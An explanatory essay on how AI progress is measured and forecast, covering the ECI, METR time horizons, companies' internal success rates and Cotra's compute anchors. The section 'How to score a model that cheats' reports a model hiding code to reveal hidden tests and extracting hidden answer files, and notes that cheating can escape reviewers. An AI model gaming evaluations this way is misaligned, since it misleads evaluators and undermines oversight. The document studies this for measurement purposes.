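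A deeper objection is that equal steps on a capability scale may not represent equal gains. One more degree on a thermometer is the same amount of heat wherever you start, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better in any sense that matters outside the test. For a task such as making a scientific discovery, the step from 0% to 1% may matter more than all the steps after it. The ECI avoids the distortion at the flat ends of each benchmark, but its unit still comes from an assumed curve. Ho and colleagues fed no dates or compute figures into the fit, so the similar rise in frontier scores each year is a real finding. But a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, which could change whether progress appears to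 have sped up or slowed down.

One way to give the numbers a meaning is to convert them into time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models that have both measures and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, compared with METR's own estimates of about 3.5 minutes and 3.6 hours. The combined score explains 85% of the variation in horizons on a logarithmic scale, while the median for single benchmarks with enough data is 62%. The agreement is reassuring because METR builds its scale in a very different way.

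### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for current models. It combined 66 software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, a broader collection called HCAST, and RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems can take an expert eight hours. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

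The procedure has four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. They have about five years of relevant experience on average.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. The geometric mean averages ratios, so one very slow person affects it less than they would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.
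3. It connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, then runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve for the probability of success against the logarithm of task length.

If t is the human time for a task and H is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

This is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, with log H in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. But METR times people to find the difficulty, while the ECI infers it from the scores of AI models. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, that gives:

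| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. A 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

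A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be much higher or lower than even. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so length is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

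*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results over three years. GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes, GPT-5 about three hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The chart of these results has become the best-known evidence on the speed of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study the chart and that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to outdo each other's scores.

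### Too few long tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't, and it is running out of the longer ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, but it still ran from about 3 to 12 hours, with an estimate of 5.3. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

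Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. It failed so few of the long tasks that a curve with a 12-hour horizon fits its results about as well as one with a much longer horizon. METR's interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

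Small decisions by analysts now visibly change horizon estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) reported an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The January change of tasks had already raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9 minutes with METR's old testing software and 6 minutes with the new software, though the intervals overlapped widely.

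Companies can also raise the estimate by training for the kind of work it covers. *How to game the METR plot*, which discusses the earlier suite, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models. One or two extra successes on those tasks would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which developers have good commercial reasons to target anyway, so progress on them may be faster than on other work of the same length.

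The human times are also open to criticism. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much the human results can matter if the horizon is instead defined as the task length where the model's success curve crosses the human one. Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's testers, so the calculation gave the absurd figure in the title, more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give 36 minutes. Yet the estimated date when AI reaches human level under this definition would move only from early to late 2026.

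If the people METR timed took twice as long as they should have on every task, the error would double every time horizon but leave the growth rate correct. An error that affected only the longest tasks would distort the growth rate, and those tasks have the fewest timed attempts.

### How to score a model that cheats

A model can also pass a test without solving the task. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

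METR's reviewers then have to decide whether to count such runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. Depending on the choice, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon comes out at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of about 25, or more than four and a half doublings. Two of the three are far beyond the 16 hours above which METR doesn't trust its suite.

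A forecaster wants to know whether the model could have done the work honestly, and none of these rules can show that. Counting every cheat as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task without cheating. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Leaving the runs out avoids bias only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do, but it seems more likely to cheat when it is stuck. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie in the test setup.

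Reviewers can also miss cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run. Cheating hidden well enough to escape these checks would count as success and lengthen the measured horizon.

### METR's harder tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of evaluations that METR published on 20 November 2026. The evaluations cover public models and focus on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

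The exponential trend continued on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. Measuring how long people take on week-long tasks is also expensive, so the result relies heavily on estimates.

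Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, they rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links this to training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Tasks that a program can check are also the easiest for METR to include, so the original suite consisted of the kind of work at which AI was improving fastest.

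### What happens inside AI companies

The November suite narrows the gap between tests and real work, but its tasks still come from an evaluator. AI companies can count how often AI agents succeed at tasks their own staff assign, and two have started to publish the results. OpenAI released monthly success rates for January to July in September 2026, then updated them in November with a revised method and a longer series. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini Argon.

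TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the November figures, which count tasks completed without human intervention. The last two rows of the table below come from drawing METR's curve through the two published success rates for each month, not from OpenAI. The human time for each range of task lengths is taken to be its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

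| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to argue that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's work and 9 minutes in Google's. He then estimates each company's benchmark horizon from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five more index points double the 80% horizon. The benchmark estimates are 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which implies about 9 hours and 6 hours. Naam says that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, overshoots by more than a hundredfold.

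Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure in the company's favour because some assignments fail when a researcher asks for something ambiguous or impossible, or when a tool breaks. For example, if a tenth of assignments were impossible, an agent that completed 72% of all assignments would have completed 80% of the possible ones. Without the adjustment, the horizon would be even shorter than 16 minutes. He says the uncertainty in this correction doesn't change his conclusions much.

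Much of the remaining gap arises because the two scales measure different people's time. METR's testers see each task for the first time, and METR recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new employee or an outside contractor. Someone who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, an estimate that Naam also cites. At ten times, OpenAI's 16 minutes of work by an insider would equal 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from 33 times to about 3 for OpenAI and from 41 to about 4 for Google. But ten is the top of the range, and a smaller factor would leave more of the gap.

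The benchmark side of the comparison also has errors. Naam's implied 9 hours is about twice the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he uses, which is 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so he is extrapolating the relationship between ECI and horizons beyond the models used to establish it. A 33-fold gap is also only five doublings. Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, so his argument depends on his separate claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark horizons.

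Whether they are depends heavily on the success rate. In the table above, the implied 80% horizon grew by about a quarter in seven months, which supports Naam. The implied 50% horizon more than doubled, which is fairly close to METR's trend. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. In OpenAI's figures they grew at different rates because the curve became flatter. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, but by October it cut them by only a little over a third. A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon much further below the 50% horizon.

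This calculation is rough, since it uses only two numbers for each month and extrapolates the 80% horizon to far below the length of the shortest tasks behind them. It matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because his figure includes an adjustment that this one lacks. The flattening is still visible in the published rates. It suggests that task length now explains less about which tasks agents fail, and OpenAI's breakdown by type of work supports this. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. From August to October, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks. A forecaster who wants to know when AI can do a whole job would learn more from the weakest of these categories than from any average.

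The two scales also define success differently. METR uses programs to check whether an answer passes. OpenAI counts a task as failed if a person had to step in, even for a brief correction, which makes its agents look worse. Other errors can make agents look better, since TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, so if they delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate at a given task length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

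METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Real work usually depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge, and success is often a matter of opinion. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it. That finding supports Naam's main point but also limits it. The companies' data show that a forecaster who reads an 8-hour horizon as a day of an insider's work will predict automation too early. They don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the horizon was never an estimate of how much of an employee's day an AI could take over.

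Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close they came, but it confirms that a model can lead the index and still fall short on one employer's ordinary tasks.

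METR has also tried a scale that replaces time with money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human expert produce the same improvement. Human experts become the cheaper choice above that budget. Unlike a list of tasks, this scale doesn't run out, because there is always some further improvement to pay for.

For a first trial, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR put the human cost of each further 1% gain at about $2,500, or 16 hours of work at $150 an hour, and stressed that this estimate is very uncertain. Six AI models tried to improve on a highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5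 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, although many weren't very original.

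## Extending a trend and stating its uncertainty

Once a capability measure covers several years, a forecaster can fit a line to the past scores and extend it. METR's paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), does this to estimate when AI systems will complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. METR chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn how a company works and become useful. Several of the choices behind the extrapolation can move the estimated date by months or years.

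### From past scores to a future date

The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose a series of measurements, in this case METR's 50% time horizons.
2. Keep only the models that set a record when they came out.
3. Transform the scale so that steady growth forms a straight line.
4. Fit a line to the transformed values by release date.
5. Extend the line until it reaches the target.
6. Repeat the calculation on altered data and report how much the answer varies.

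The estimated growth rate depends on the choice of series. Using the same method, METR found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and every 143 days on its own tasks for 2024 models. The estimates of human completion time probably explain part of the gap. SWE-bench's annotators guessed how long an engineer who knew the code would need, and they underestimated the time for the easiest problems most. This makes weak models' horizons look shorter than they were, which exaggerates growth.

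Keeping only record-setting models removes small, cheap models and later models that copy earlier ones, which would otherwise obscure how fast the best models improve. But a model that got lucky in testing is more likely to count as a record. Because recent measurements are the noisiest, luck may make the trend line slightly too steep.

A horizon that keeps doubling traces an ever steeper curve, but its logarithm traces a straight line:

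log₂ H = a + b × t

H is the horizon and t is the release date. The values of a and b come from least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The doubling time is 1/b, which was 207 days in METR's fit. The ECI can be fitted without a logarithm because frontier scores on it already rise in a roughly straight line.

For the last step, METR uses a bootstrap. It randomly resamples the task families, with repeats allowed, then the tasks in each family and the runs on each task, and refits everything. Across 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. METR's central date for month-long tasks is mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. An earlier version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which lacked the newest models, gave a range of late 2028 to early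 2031.

### What the interval covers

METR is more confident in the slope of the line than in the horizon of any one model, because a set of tasks that AIs find easy for their length would lengthen every measured horizon without changing the slope. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the true date for reaching a given horizon would be only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at seven months per doubling.

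Individual models also scatter around the trend line. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, well above the line. Extrapolating from o3 instead, with a 207-day doubling time, gives a horizon of a month of work around the end of 2028, half a year before METR's central date. o3 is the better starting point only if its long horizon reflected faster progress rather than a fluke. Scatter also tends to make the first model with a month-long horizon arrive earlier than the line implies, since one unusually good model is enough to cross the threshold.

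Some published intervals leave out scatter around the trend. Ho and colleagues found that frontier scores on the original scale of their index, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gives a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They convert this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, an 11.5-fold range. Uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly all of that range. Over three years, the low and high slopes lead to scores 0.66 units apart, which the conversion formula turns into a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.66), or about 11. The interval therefore includes almost no allowance for scatter or for error in the formula, which they fitted to models with horizons of hours, not weeks.

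A forecast given in weeks also needs to specify whether they are calendar weeks or working weeks. A score of 4.4 converts to roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock time but 48 working weeks. Raising the score by 0.1 makes the horizon 45% longer, so rounding alone can shift the result by weeks.

METR's interval omits possible future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results carry over to real work. The paper attributes most of its authors' uncertainty to these two sources. One of its main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Nobody can yet check whether 80% intervals of this kind contain the right answer 80% of the time because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has too few resolved forecasts.

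METR scored its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work, such as limited resources or a changing environment. AIs did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. However, none of the tasks was very messy. Second Thoughts notes they averaged 3.2 out of 16 and never exceeded 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. It compares AI progress with manufacturing, where costs fall as production grows, but faster for transistors than for wind turbines. AI could likewise improve more slowly at some kinds of work, and METR's trend line would then give the wrong date for that work.

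### How far back to look

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three windows. The last column of the table uses each one to extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. A horizon of one 167-hour month is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away.

| Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days (older task suite) | February 2028 |
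| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | none published | January 2027 |

The choice of window changes the forecast date by 13 months, while the 95% interval for the middle window spans only seven, from March to October 2027. A forecaster who picks one window and reports only its interval therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

A long window averages over more models but gives the wrong rate if growth has changed, while a short window reflects recent conditions but has few data points. METR had little confidence in its 2024–2025 trend because only seven frontier models fell in that period. Estimates from long and short windows used to agree more closely. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that growth since 2023, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of growth since 2019.

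Part of the later disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 196-day figure barely changed, but METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined their old scores with the newer models' new ones.

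The table also mixes two versions of METR's analysis. The January doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. The effect on the slope is probably small. If the correction took 20% off the newest models and nothing off those from early 2024, the 89-day doubling time would become about 92 days. A chart by Poleg, based on a later METR results file with 26 models, gives doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

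The starting point is also uncertain. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

METR's fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. A few real failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which stretched it out at the long end. Without them, the curve could drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times may also inflate the best models' horizons. METR roughly estimates that correcting for them would cut those horizons by about 30%, though it can't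 rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

These corrections have a limited effect on the forecast date because the horizon grows by doubling. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours adds three quarters of a doubling, which delays the month-long date by two to five months, depending on the window. The required success rate has a larger effect. In METR's 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a doubling time of 131 days, closing a gap of that size takes another nine to eleven months.

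### Testing for a break

The short window is the right one if growth really changed in 2024. To test for such a change, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, using the breakpoint date that best fits the data, and compares their slopes.

Ho and colleagues ran this test on frontier scores and found a break in April 2024. Scores rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. They had set a ratio of 2 as the threshold for declaring an acceleration, so the result fell just short of it.

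Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known history. When growth doubled and the noise was moderate, the test detected the change within two or three months. But when growth had not changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Because the computer chooses the breakpoint, random noise has many chances to look like an acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

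METR's data provide some of that evidence. The formula that converts index scores into time horizons gives doubling times of about 195 days before the break and 100 days after it. METR's own figures are 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. This match is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons and both series follow many of the same models. But the near-doubling of the slope comes from benchmark scores alone, and growth in METR's horizons sped up by a similar factor.

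The estimated break comes about five months before the first reasoning model. Reasoning models are still the obvious explanation if that date is imprecise, which is likely with so few record-setting models. Otherwise, something else had already sped up progress.

A backtest, which gives a method only the data up to a past date, shows how far off a forecast is when it misses a break in the trend. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as a worst case because every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model.

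METR's original trend would have missed by more over the next year. On the current task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of a little over three hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval that started at 5 hours. METR had measured a faster rate among 2024 models, one doubling every 143 days, which gives between five and six hours, just inside that interval. This check uses only two models, and Opus 4.6 may have been an outlier, but the original trend's forecast was too low, as it would be if there had been a break toward faster growth.

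### Curves that bend

A break is a sudden change, but growth can also speed up or slow down gradually. On METR's data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Small changes in the data would therefore greatly change the estimate of where growth levels off.

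Milder bends are harder to exclude. In the table below, every forecast starts from 12 hours in February 2026 with a first doubling of 131 days. Depending on the forecast, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. The 10% is only an illustration.

| Human time for the task | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
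| One month (167 hours) | April 2027 | June 2027 | August 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | September 2028 | October 2029 |
| 100 years (200,000 hours) | November 2028 | February 2031 | February 2036 |

For month-long tasks, the forecast depends less on the curve's shape than on the window of data used to fit it. For tasks of 100 work-years, the shape matters most, and the forecasts span more than seven years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029.

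An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would by definition have an infinite horizon, as METR's paper acknowledges. A purely exponential trend never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI by some date must also expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, though the past data don't show when. Slower growth in compute would make horizons grow more slowly.

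METR's method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount, which may not be true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using the same curve for every AI. Their model predicted results left out of the fitting better than the standard method did.

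The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in measured horizons, but their result suggests another reason why growth looked fast in 2024. The best models' horizons went from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 40 with o1, crossing the whole flat stretch. The flat stretch can explain at most the early part of the acceleration, because growth didn't slow once horizons passed 30 minutes. They went from one hour to 12 in the following year. Nguyen and Fithian advise analysts to recheck the relationship whenever a suite gains longer tasks. A forecast for month-long tasks extends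 the relationship to tasks far longer than any METR has timed people on.

### Forecasting a single benchmark

Researchers have also forecast scores on individual benchmarks, often from training compute. According to Ho and colleagues' literature review, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found these scores moderately predictable from compute. Later work by Schaeffer and others showed that predictability depends on how a benchmark measures success.

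In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying abilities explain most of the differences between models' benchmark scores. Within a family of similar models, those abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster can therefore predict ability first and then convert it into a score, using existing models instead of training new ones. In *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used compute and other measures to forecast agents' benchmark results.

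The formula behind the ECI shows how the second step works. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, should score

1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (2.65 − 3))) = 33%

If frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year, the best model a year later would have a capability of 3.2 and should score 60% on the test. The 95% interval for the yearly rise, 0.45 to 0.67, gives a range of 55% to 65% for that score. This range includes only the uncertainty in the yearly rise. A model that is unusually good or bad at this kind of test could easily score outside it. Claude models, for example, score higher on coding than predicted.

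Forecasts are least reliable for new, hard benchmarks where current models score close to zero. On the benchmark above, a rise from 1% to 2% equals almost eight months of progress, while a rise from 50% to 51% equals about two weeks. At such low scores, one lucky answer on a 100-question test can therefore move the forecast by almost eight months. Owen had already noted that prediction is especially hard before scores begin to climb steeply.

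Forecasts can also go wrong near the top of the scale, because errors in a benchmark's questions or answers can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose the real ceiling is 90% and the best model scores 85%. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will predict 94% for the following year. With the correct ceiling, the same growth in capability gives 88%. Someone unaware of the errors could mistake the shortfall for a slowdown in AI progress.

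## Models that ask when there will be enough compute

Benchmark trends begin with what AI systems can already do. Compute-based models begin at the other end, with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a system that has some target ability. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the effective compute that the target ability requires. Nobody knows this number, so the estimate is a probability distribution over many possible values.
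2. Project how much effective compute the largest training run will use in each future year.
3. For each year, add up the probability of every requirement that the projected amount would meet.

In symbols:

P(ability is affordable by year t) = P(requirement ≤ effective compute available in year t)

Early models compared computers' operations per second with the brain's. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. These forecasts left out the compute needed for training.

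### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind centres on training and comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her target for transformative AI (TAI) is a single AI model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander adds in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* that such a model would probably have to be about as smart as a person, which is why people often read her dates as AGI dates.

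Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train this model with 2020 algorithms. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and tried to estimate how much computation "trained" it. That amount can reasonably be defined in several ways, so she used six definitions, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000 because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

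The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm. With 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three neural-network anchors start from the size of the brain and use a formula to estimate the training cost:

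training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at around 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α about 0.8. A model ten times larger therefore needs 6.3 times as many examples and 63 times as much training compute.

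H is the effective horizon length, or how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A second or so of data may be enough for writing grammatical English, and handling a customer-service call should require a few minutes of data at most. But learning a new skill over several months may require training examples that each last months, and Cotra thought a transformative model might need this ability. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years) horizons.

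The last anchor, the genome anchor, keeps the brain's processing speed but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in human DNA.

Cotra then gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷ FLOP. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, had used about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If slightly more compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and almost nothing from most of the others.

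Her weights for the six anchors add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total compute would not be enough, in which case she assumed no transformative model would arrive this century.

### From the requirement to a date

A simplified version of the second half of the model needs four assumptions:

- The largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, and each dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate for Grok 4.
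- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. That limit is about $240 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year.
- Better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, starting in 2020.

The halving times, the pace of spending and the 1% limit follow Cotra's inputs as Epoch AI described them in a 2022 explainer. Her halving time for algorithms was two to three years, and the example uses the midpoint.

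Algorithms improve fourfold between 2020 and 2025, so the 2025 run is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2^(1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2.5) ≈ 2.5 each year until spending reaches its limit in 2042, when growth falls to 1.8× each year. The table shows when the largest run would meet each anchor's median requirement. The medians come from Epoch's explainer and the weights from Cotra's text.

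| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year the run is large enough | Weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 2037 | 25% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2054 | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 | 90% |

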